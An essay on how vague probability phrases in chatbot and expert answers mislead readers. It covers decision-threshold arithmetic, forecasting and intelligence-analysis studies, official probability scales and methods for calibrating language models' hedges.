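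The five invented readers take "a real plausibility" to mean 15, 30, 50, 65 and 80%, so three would pay for the $800 inspection and two wouldn't. Suppose the chatbot's evidence justifies a probability of 30%. The inspection then saves $600 on average (0.3 × $2,000), so the three who pay each lose an expected $200, which averages $120 across all five readers. If the evidence justifies 60%, the inspection saves $1,200 on average, so the two who skip it each lose an expected $400, which averages $160 across all five.

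| Probability the evidence justifies | Better choice | Readers who choose wrongly | Expected loss for each of them | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Skip | 3 | $700 | $420 |
| 30% | Skip | 3 | $200 | $120 |
| 40% | Either | None | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | Pay | 2 | $400 | $160 |
| 95% | Pay | 2 | $1,100 | $440 |

The phrase "a real plausibility" does no harm when the probability is 40%, where both choices are equally good. It does the most harm when the evidence is strong, because at 5% or 95% the homeowner had an easy decision and the wording made it hard. A chatbot shouldn't use that phrase when it is 95% sure, but models often fail to match their wording to their confidence.

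A wrong number can cost readers more than a vague phrase. If the evidence justifies 30% and the chatbot writes "60%", all five readers pay and the average loss is $200, compared with $120 for "a real plausibility". The size of the error matters less than whether it puts the number on the wrong side of the threshold. Writing "5%" would be a bigger error than "45%", but only "45%" would cost these readers money.

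### When vagueness costs nothing

If an inspection costs $500 and prevents a loss of $5,000, it is worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 10%. All five readers put the chance higher than that, so they all pay. Replacing "a real plausibility" with "about 48%", its average reading, wouldn't change anyone's choice. But if the evidence justifies only 5%, they are all wrong to pay, because each spends $500 to save $250 on average. "About 48%" would have led them to the same mistake, so the problem is that the wording is too strong, not that it's vague.

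Vagueness also does little harm when the reader can ask a follow-up question. A homeowner who asks "Roughly what percentage?" and gets a good estimate loses only a few seconds.

When readers' thresholds are unknown, we can average the cost over all of them, as with the gap between readers. Suppose the evidence justifies *p* and a reader takes the phrase to mean *q*. That reader chooses wrongly only if the threshold *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and the mistake then costs |*p* − *t*| × *L*. If every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally common, the average cost is

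(*p* − *q*)² × *L*/2

If *L* is $2,000, a reader who mistakes 30% for 50% loses $40 on average. For the five readers of "a real plausibility", the average loss is $87 when the evidence justifies 30%. The reader who answered 80% accounts for more than half of the five readers' combined loss because the formula squares the gap.

### What rounding to a few phrases loses

Even if all readers understood phrases in the same way, a writer with only a few phrases would have to round probabilities to fit them. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy this rounding loses. It used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts were numerical probabilities that 1,832 people gave between 2011 and 2015 for 380 yes-or-no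 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The researchers sorted these numbers into categories that matched common verbal expressions, then replaced each number with the midpoint of its category. When the categories were "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They measured accuracy before and after this change with the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

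| Wording | Number of categories | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official phrases for American intelligence analysts, 2015 version | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven phrases of equal width | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Verbs such as "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

*Superforecasters* were the top 2% of participants each year. Rounding raised their scores by a large percentage partly because their original scores were so good. If someone gives 98% to an event that then happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to two categories turns 98% into 75% and raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, but the superforecasters' median still rose 142% with two categories.

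Friedman and colleagues argue from these results that analysts should add numbers to their words. Their case is strong against verbs and confidence levels, but weaker against a list of seven phrases with official definitions, because forecasters as a whole lost less than 1% in accuracy with that list. When the seven phrases covered equal ranges of probability, the average loss wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss was.

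Rounding sometimes improved scores. When the researchers rounded forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal categories, the median Brier score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%, though the average got worse. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. Rounding toward the middle can help overconfident people, and it could also help a chatbot that is often confidently wrong.

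The study assumes that everyone takes a phrase to mean the midpoint of its category, so it leaves out disagreement between readers. The assumption is reasonable because a forecast needs a number to be scored, and an analyst who writes "high confidence" could mean something closer to 70% or to 90%. But it means that the losses in the table are only part of what is lost by using words.

The formula for average cost allows a rough comparison between having few phrases and having readers who disagree about them. Rounding to seven equal categories moves a probability by about 7 points at most, which would cost the homeowner no more than about $5. Rounding to two categories moves it by up to 25 points and costs up to $63. The five readers of "a real plausibility" lost $87 on average because they disagreed. Those readers are invented, but real readers' interpretations of "realistic possibility"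 vary about as widely. For phrases like these, disagreement between readers is probably a bigger problem than the small number of phrases.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed forces, evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Chiefs agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said that he and his colleagues had expected people to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable, and he approved an invasion that failed. Friedman and colleagues retell this story from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden.

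In the full text of the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Chiefs assessed the landing itself favorably but made ultimate success depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They then wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" and that, even without full results at once, it could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow. They also called the supply arrangements "marginal at best".

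Besides asking what "fair" meant, someone applying the clairvoyance test would have to ask what counted as "ultimate success", by when, and whether the fair chance already assumed an uprising. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* makes the estimate conditional on significant local support developing within two days. Suppose, for illustration, that the Chiefs gave the plan a 60% chance with an uprising and almost none without one, and put the chance of an uprising at 50%. Their overall estimate would be about 30%, but a reader who missed the condition could think it was 60%.

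There are several reasons not to blame the phrase for the invasion. The Chiefs assessed a landing near the port of Trinidad, but the exiles landed somewhere else. Gray gave his explanation years after the failure and may have remembered more doubt than he had felt. A CIA article on the agency's internal investigation cites the historian Piero Gleijeses, who argued that the White House and the CIA held incompatible beliefs about how the invasion would turn out. Kennedy's administration thought the exiles could escape into the countryside and fight on as guerrillas, and a percentage wouldn't have corrected that belief.

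No one knows how low the odds would have had to be for Kennedy to reject the plan. If he thought it worth trying at 20%, he would have approved it at 30% too. But he resented that his advisers hadn't expressed their doubts more clearly, which suggests that a lower figure would have mattered to him. The phrase probably reassured him more than the Chiefs intended, but it was one of several causes of his decision.

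### Do people trust a doubtful answer less?

Experiments with chatbots measure three things. *Trust* is what people say they think of an answer or a chatbot, *reliance* is whether they follow an answer without checking it, and *decision quality* is how often they make the right choice. A hedge can change one of these without changing the others.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on trust, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

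People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a sign of low confidence rated it at 3.62. The researchers assigned these signs without regard to whether the answer was right. The same people rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The signs therefore influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though neither effect was large.

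Trust, sentiment and perceived accuracy often didn't differ between people who saw an indicator and people who saw none. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no detectable effect on trust, which shows that people then judged the chatbot mostly by whether it was right. We can't infer much about real use from this second result, because a homeowner has to choose before anyone opens the wall to check.

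People also lost more trust in the chatbot when it had shown misplaced confidence. After the reveal, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a sign of high confidence and by 0.41 points among those who had seen a sign of low confidence. This gives developers who want people to keep using a chatbot some reason to let it express uncertainty.

The researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "85% confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but a reader who makes that last assumption would skip a check that the number was meant to encourage.

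Lowering people's trust in an answer helps only if the answer is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in answers from three models with the models' confidence. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the models', a difference the researchers call the *calibration gap*. They then selected the cases in which the type of explanation people read matched the model's confidence. In these cases, the gap was substantially narrower for all three models, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap didn't close completely, and the result is about what people believed, so it doesn't show whether they acted differently.

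### Do people rely on it less?

Deciding whether to check an answer also involves a threshold. If checking takes $2 worth of time and acting on a false answer would cost $20, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. Even a vague hedge can help, because the reader only needs to be able to tell from it that the chance is above 10%.

Some hedges seem to very strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

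| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A model that is 95% sure can truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", yet almost nobody relied on an answer that began this way. The word "maybe" could be responsible, since it appears in nearly all the phrases at the bottom of the list. Still, a model that adds such an opening just to sound polite will lead people to throw away good answers. The differences in the middle of the list are less certain. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which is consistent with about 25 judgments per phrase. If so, the true figure for "I'm pretty sure" could be anywhere from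 about a third to 70%.

The clearest sign that hedging can help comes from a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used models that are now old. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes the main result, which was that answers opening with "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely on the model less when it was wrong. The impersonal opening "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, even though it gave no less information about the chance of an error.

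Villavicencio and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a chatbot that was right on four and wrong on four. They could follow links in the answer or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The rest saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that showed how uncertain the model was about each word.

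People who saw scores for each step checked less. They clicked on links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less often. (The researchers report different click rates elsewhere, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.) People who saw scores were also less confident in their final answers. The researchers suggest that people judged the answer by the scores instead of by outside sources. Relying on the scores this way makes sense only if they are accurate, and in this experiment the model estimated them itself.

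Vague wording can also put readers on their guard without any score. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to read long answers and mark anything that seemed uncertain. Vague or thinly explained passages raised their doubts, but so did very specific details, and sometimes participants couldn't tell whether they really doubted a passage. The researchers point out that someone who notices a doubtful sentence still has to work out why it matters and what to do about it. A homeowner who is uneasy about "a real plausibility" may not know what to check.

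### Do they make better decisions?

In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, none of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

| What people saw | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
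| Shading for each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The shading changed how much people relied on the chatbot but not how accurate their decisions were overall. It raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about six points, and because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, the gain and the loss canceled out. In everyday use, where a chatbot is right more often than not, the same change could raise accuracy slightly, but so would trusting the chatbot more without any shading.

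With 48 people in each group, the experiment behind this null result could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. The questions were hard, and models often overestimate their own confidence, so the scores may have carried little useful information. The displays used numbers and colors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clearer phrase would beat a vague one. A direct test would give some people an answer with "a real plausibility" and others the same answer with "about 30%", tell them what they could lose with each choice, and record how much they lost.

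### Medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a disease that a patient probably doesn't have. Suppose treatment brings a benefit *B* to a patient with pneumonia and does harm *H* to one without it. Treating is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

If antibiotics help an infected patient nine times as much as they harm an uninfected one, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of infection is above 10%. Serious diseases with fairly safe treatments have low thresholds like this. For these diseases, the hedges that matter most are phrases such as "unlikely" and "cannot be excluded", because they could mean a probability above or below the threshold. "Probably" matters less because it would lead nearly any doctor to treat.

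The middle 80% of readers in Kucharski's quiz put "unlikely" between 5% and 30%, so a report that calls pneumonia unlikely could lead one doctor to treat and another to send the patient home. Doctors may read the word more consistently than the public, but the wrong choice can do harm in either direction. This example assumes that untreated pneumonia does nine times as much harm as a needless course of antibiotics. If the true probability of pneumonia is 20%, withholding treatment does more expected harm than treating, and the difference equals the harm of one needless course (0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1). If the probability is 5%, treating does more expected harm, by about half that amount.

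"Cannot be excluded" is even less helpful. Taken literally, it means only that the probability is above zero, so a radiologist could truthfully use it for 2% or for 40%. Rabaey and colleagues found the phrase 71 times in 1,473 chest X-ray reports. About one in seven findings in these reports was tentative, and the most common hedge was "or", with 373 uses. A report of "pneumonia or fluid" doesn't indicate which is more likely, so a doctor who would treat them differently has to guess.

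Doctors don't fully agree even on which hedges are stronger. Of the six who checked the researchers' ranking, one general practitioner agreed with it on 41 of the 50 pairs of phrases and another on 33, so these two disagreed with each other on at least eight pairs. Both would normally receive such reports. Agreement among all six was substantial, though, with a kappa of 0.72. Rabaey and colleagues didn't follow any patients, so their work shows that the wording leaves room for different treatment, but not whether anyone was treated wrongly.

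They also defend hedging in radiology as deliberate and useful, because it informs other doctors of real diagnostic doubt. That is a good reason to report the doubt, but doing so doesn't require a phrase that covers everything from 2% to 40%. Omissions can be just as unclear. If a radiologist writes "congestive heart failure" without mentioning whether the heart is enlarged, the reader can't tell whether the radiologist saw a heart of normal size or just kept the report short.

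A patient who would accept up to a 1% risk of a serious side effect would take a drug if "rare" meant at most 0.1%, the official European limit, but refuse it if a chatbot put "rare" at 4%. They would then miss a treatment they would have chosen if the chatbot had given the official figure.

In the blood pressure question used by Warren and colleagues, the right answer gave a usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Both ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional. People were cautious about medicine in general, rating the medical answers somewhat less accurate than the gardening ones whichever indicator they saw. But a warning that appears in both answers can't help a patient tell which dose is safe.

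## What makes an uncertain answer clear?

An uncertain answer can lack a definite claim, lack a clear probability, or use wording that doesn't match the information the model has. Government bodies and researchers have tried several remedies, but most leave at least one of these faults uncorrected.

| Remedy | Supplies a missing claim? | Makes the probability clear? | Matches wording to what the model knows? |
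|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a scale that defines each phrase | No | Only for readers who use the scale | No |
| Print a number or range | No | Mostly | No |
| Rewrite the answer to fit a corrected estimate | No | Partly | Yes, on similar questions |
| Train the model to hedge when its repeated answers disagree | No | Partly | With its confidence, but not with the truth |
| Train the model on how well readers can forecast from its text | Partly | Partly | Yes, on questions with known answers |

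### Three official scales

Kent never got the agencies to adopt his five phrases, but later officials succeeded with similar lists. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel's 2021 report still used such terms, as R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) describes. American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

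| Level | IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| High | Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Fairly high | Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| Middle | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
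| Fairly low | Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Low | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Lowest | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% |

The scales define ordinary words differently. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist and a "realistic possibility" to a British analyst. If a chatbot followed one of these scales without naming it, the homeowner would have to guess which one.

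The IPCC's categories also overlap, because "likely" covers 66% to 100%. A scientist who is 99% sure can truthfully write "likely", but readers then learn less than the scientist knows. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer a probability range or a full distribution when there is enough information to give one.

The UK government chose the terms in its probability yardstick to match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible. It seems not to have succeeded with "realistic possibility", which the median reader in Kucharski's quiz took to mean a 60% chance. The yardstick also has gaps between its approximate ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 50% has no phrase for it.

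Even a reader who has memorized a scale may not be able to act on it. On the American scale, "very unlikely" covers probabilities both above and below the homeowner's 10% threshold, so the homeowner can't tell from the term whether a $500 inspection is justified.

The rules that accompany the scales would improve the leak answer more than the scales themselves. ODNI tells analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, and not to avoid difficult judgments just to lower the risk of being wrong. It also tells them to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change their estimate. British guidance warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgment without making it clear. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* says analysts should explain any probability wording they use from outside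 the yardstick.

American and British analysts also keep probability separate from the strength of the evidence. A surveyor with records of 500 similar leaks and a neighbor who is guessing could both put the chance of rot at 30%, but the neighbor's figure is more likely to change. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low to show how strong the evidence is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two in a sentence like "we have moderate confidence that rot is likely".

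### Do readers follow a scale?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the IPCC's scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the scientists had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities that seemed consistent with the sentence.

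One group received no guidance, while another saw the official scale and could reopen it at any time. The researchers counted a person's range as consistent only if all of it lay within the official range.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Consistent ranges, no scale | Consistent ranges, scale available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
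| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, because someone who took "very likely" to mean 85 to 95% would count as only partly consistent. But even with the scale available, 27% of people's ranges lay entirely outside the official ones, compared with 30% without it. People's best estimates were also too close to 50%, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones.

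The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the errors. To get enough examples of negative phrases, the researchers had replaced "likely" with "unlikely", or "very likely" with "very unlikely", in four sentences. This produced double negatives, such as a sentence calling it unlikely that there has *not* been significant warming. People could have misread such a sentence even if they understood "unlikely". But double negatives can't explain the results for "very likely", which were just as poor.

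Two further groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, the format Budescu and colleagues recommend. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues later tested it on 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. According to a summary from Fordham University, most people took "very likely" in one of the sentences to mean about 70%, and only a small minority put it above 90%. For the most extreme phrases, printing numbers beside the words doubled the share of readings that fit the official meaning.

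If only a small share of readers interpret a term within the official range, doubling that share can still leave most readers outside it. The experiments also asked people what the scientists meant, and people can repeat a printed number without using it in a decision. Still, printing the number takes almost no effort and works better than a table the reader has to look up. The case for printing it is stronger in a chatbot's answer, where the homeowner would have no table at all.

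Budescu (2016) later proposed that IPCC scientists print a numerical range beside each phrase, and narrow it when the data support a narrower one. They could then write "likely (65–75%)" instead of using the whole range for "likely".

### The objection to numbers

The usual argument against numerical probabilities is that they look more exact than the evidence behind them. The UK government gives this as its reason for using words instead of figures such as 55%, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. The dispute is old. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its major report series in January 1976.

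The objection is good against "43%" in a chatbot's answer about what is inside a wall nobody has opened, but weaker against "about 40%" or "30 to 50%", which show the reader roughly how imprecise the estimate is.

When an agency defines "likely" as 55 to 75%, its analysts have to decide whether a probability falls inside that range before they can use the word. Leaving out the figures only hides that decision from the reader. Estimates based on judgment can also contain useful detail. In the Good Judgment Project, rounding forecasters' figures into a few categories made their scores worse.

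A clear number can still be inaccurate. A chatbot can put the chance of rot at 30% when three-quarters of such floors are rotten, and a homeowner may trust that figure more than they would a phrase. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But some called percentages vague, because nobody had explained how the chatbot arrived at them or what they measured. A number should therefore come with the event it refers to and a short reason.

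The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer, and 59% thought so for everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. Developers therefore shouldn't count on users to ask for a percentage when an answer is vague.

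### When one number is too many

If a coin lands heads 500 times in a thousand tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is about 50%. A person might also answer "50%" for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but only because they have no reason to favor either side. The theory of *imprecise probabilities* distinguishes these cases by allowing a range, such as 49 to 51% for the first coin and 20 to 80% for the second.

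Formally, the speaker keeps a set of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. The *lower probability* of an event is its smallest probability under any distribution in the set, and the *upper probability* is its largest. If the lower probability of rot is 30%, the upper probability of no rot is 70%.

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They distinguish *first-order uncertainty*, about which response is right, from *second-order uncertainty*, about what the probabilities should be. They prompt the model for both, then process its replies into measurements. They argue that methods built for single probabilities fail in particular when a question is ambiguous, when the model has to learn from examples in the prompt, and when it assesses its own answers.

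The leak question is hard to answer with a single number because "damage" is ambiguous. A model might put the chance of damage at 80% if the word includes damp and at 30% if it means rot. Averaging these to 55% gives a figure that is wrong under both readings. A range of 30 to 80% is less misleading, but a separate number for each reading would be clearer still.

A range can also show whether the homeowner needs to learn more before deciding. The $800 inspection saves $2,000 if there is rot, so its expected gain is 2,000*p* − 800 dollars, where *p* is the probability of rot.

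| Range for the chance of rot | Expected gain from paying | What the homeowner should do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 35% | −$400 to −$100 | Skip the inspection |
| 45 to 60% | $100 to $400 | Pay for it |
| 30 to 60% | −$200 to $400 | Find out more, or decide how much risk to accept |

A single figure of 45% would have hidden the problem in the last row. But ranges can be evasive too. "Somewhere between 5 and 95%" sounds candid but rules out almost nothing. Rewarding a model only for ranges that contain the right probability would encourage it to make every range wide, so the score also has to penalize width.

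### Rewriting an answer to match the evidence

An answer that says "95%" doesn't help if the model should have said 60%. Yeh and colleagues' method, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tries to correct such mistakes after the model has written its answer. Here is how it could handle the leak question, with invented figures.

1. **Estimate.** The model answers 20 times, and 14 of its answers predict that a surveyor will tell the homeowner to replace a joist. The method turns these counts into a Beta distribution with α = 14 and β = 6, which has a mean of 70%. (It can instead start from the wording of one answer, or from the probabilities the model gave to its words.)
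2. **Correct.** A formula adjusts the mean, using what the developer has learned from questions with known answers. If the model is usually overconfident, 70% might become 51%.
3. **Retrieve a phrase.** The method searches a list of hedges, each with its own Beta distribution of readers' probabilities. It picks the 30 whose means are closest to 51%, then keeps the five whose whole curves are most similar to the corrected one.
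4. **Rewrite.** A second language model receives the original answer and the five hedges, and rewrites the answer to convey that level of confidence without changing its meaning.

The correction in the second step is called *Platt scaling*. It works on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which it multiplies by one number *w* and shifts by another number *b*:

corrected log-odds = *w* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*

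With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.4, an estimate of 70% becomes 51%, and 95% becomes 75%. Yeh and colleagues fitted *w* and *b* on the first 30% of each set of questions and tested the method on the rest. They used five open models and three benchmarks: exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The method worked best when its starting signal was agreement between repeated answers.

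| Questions | Average cut in calibration error | Average cut in Faithfulness Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 22% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 45% | 66% |

The calibration results are more useful here than the Faithfulness Divergence scores, which can improve when wording becomes vaguer. The method also did better than asking the model to hedge. When the researchers gave the rewriting model only the Beta distribution, without the list of phrases, its wording followed the corrected estimates much less closely. A correction learned on one set of questions still helped on the others, though often less. For example, the correction learned on MMLU cut calibration error on SQuAD 2.0 by 31%.

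No people read the rewritten answers. The same three small models that rated the phrases for the list also rated the final wording. If all three misinterpreted a hedge in the same way, the method would choose it for the wrong probability, and their final ratings wouldn't reveal the error. The models' average ratings correlate well with human ones, but a homeowner could interpret the rewritten answer differently than the models did.

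The method also isn't designed to choose clear phrases. Yeh and colleagues correct the mean but keep the concentration, because no outcome shows how much readers ought to disagree. They then look for phrases with a similar spread. When the signal comes from 20 repeated answers, the concentration is 20 for every question. For a mean near 50%, the search therefore favors phrases with a standard deviation of about 11 points, even if the list contains a clearer phrase with the same mean. A developer who wanted clear answers could change the third step to choose the phrase with the least reader spread among those with nearly the right mean.

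The last step keeps the meaning of the original answer, including its faults. If the model had written "the leak has affected the structure", the rewrite might have a better probability phrase, but it would still use the vague word "affected".

### Training a model to hedge

Sampling 20 answers to every question is slow and expensive. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do the sampling once, during training, so that the model can later hedge in a single attempt. They call this *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*. They build the training examples as follows:

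1. Take one of the model's own answers to a question.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how many of its other answers contradict it.
4. Add a hedge that fits that confidence, using a fixed table based on the review by Vogel and colleagues.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions, and skipped the second step because nearly all the answers contained just one claim. They trained three open models on the results. In one version, a second model added the hedge to the sentence itself ("It is very likely that..."). In the other, a short sentence such as "It is likely" followed the original answer. On a single high-end processor, creating the training data took 15 hours and training each model took about two and a half.

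| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to express uncertainty | Trained, hedge within the sentence | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The scores are cMFG, which measures faithful calibration and weights every level of confidence equally. OLMo 2 13B kept most of its gain on two other sets of factual questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 when the hedge was inside the sentence. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points after training.

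These gains are less conclusive than they look, because a model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score about 0.75. The trained models are probably doing something better than that, since their sample answers use different hedges for different levels of confidence.

The table of hedges also has problems. It assigns "possible" to confidence between 40 and 55%, although people disagree sharply about what that word means. It assigns "certain" to anything above 90% and "impossible" to anything up to 10%, so a model could call its own answer impossible because nine out of ten attempts contradicted it. When asked who directed a film, one trained model replied that a particular man was unlikely to have directed it. This matches the model's confidence, but the user would have learned more from "I don't know".

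Eikema and colleagues' method doesn't need questions with known answers, so it is easy to apply to new subjects. For the same reason, training can't correct a mistake the model makes repeatedly. If all ten answers wrongly predict sound joists, the model learns to be "certain" of it. The rewriting method might lower that confidence, because its correction comes from checked answers.

Both methods assume that the answer already contains a claim worth hedging. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues train a model to write text that helps readers make calibrated predictions. The model writes a passage, a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question, and the model earns a higher reward when those probabilities are closer to the truth. In both automated and human tests, they report better calibration than models trained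 only for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy.

The Brier score shows why this reward discourages vagueness. If the true chance of rot is *p* and a reader forecasts *q*, the reader's expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

where lower is better. The wording can change only the first part, which is the same squared gap that determines the homeowner's average cost over all thresholds. With a 30% chance of rot, readers told "30%" would score 0.21 on average. The five invented readers of "a real plausibility" would average about 0.30.

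A passage that never mentions joists doesn't help anyone forecast rot, so this kind of training also rewards claims that bear on the question. But one simulated reader always interprets "likely" in much the same way, so the model could learn to write for that reader alone. Training with many simulated readers, whose interpretations vary as much as people's do, would penalize phrases that they interpret differently. It would still need related questions with known answers, which are rarely available for advice about one particular house.

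### Answers that don't need a number

Some questions have no probability to report. Suppose the homeowner asks whether it's wrong to rent out the room without telling the tenant about the leak. No inspection could help anyone score the answer "There is a 70% chance that it's wrong." A clear answer includes a position, a reason and what would change that position: "Yes, I think it's wrong, because the tenant can't weigh a risk they don't know about. I'd think differently if you had repaired the pipe and a surveyor had found no damage." A chatbot that doesn't take a side can say so and set out the considerations.

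"It depends" can also be a clear answer if it is complete enough for readers to know which advice applies to them. For example, a chatbot can explain that someone with ample savings should skip the $800 inspection if the chance of rot is below 40%, while someone who couldn't pay a $2,000 repair bill might reasonably buy it even if the chance is lower.

When the question leaves out a fact, the chatbot should ask for it or answer each case separately. If a user asks, "Is it safe to leave this?", it could reply, "If the water supply pipe is leaking, no. Turn the water off now. If it's the drain from the sink, you can wait for the plumber as long as nobody uses the sink." Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly advise climate scientists to describe the conditions for each outcome when a quantity could turn out positive or negative.

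Sometimes nobody knows the missing fact. The IPCC does not allow its writers to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and when evidence is limited and experts disagree, it says so. If a homeowner asks whether a new sealant will last ten years, an AI could answer, "Nobody has tested it for more than two years, so I can't tell you." This answer makes a definite claim about the tests, which the homeowner can check, without presenting a guess as a forecast.

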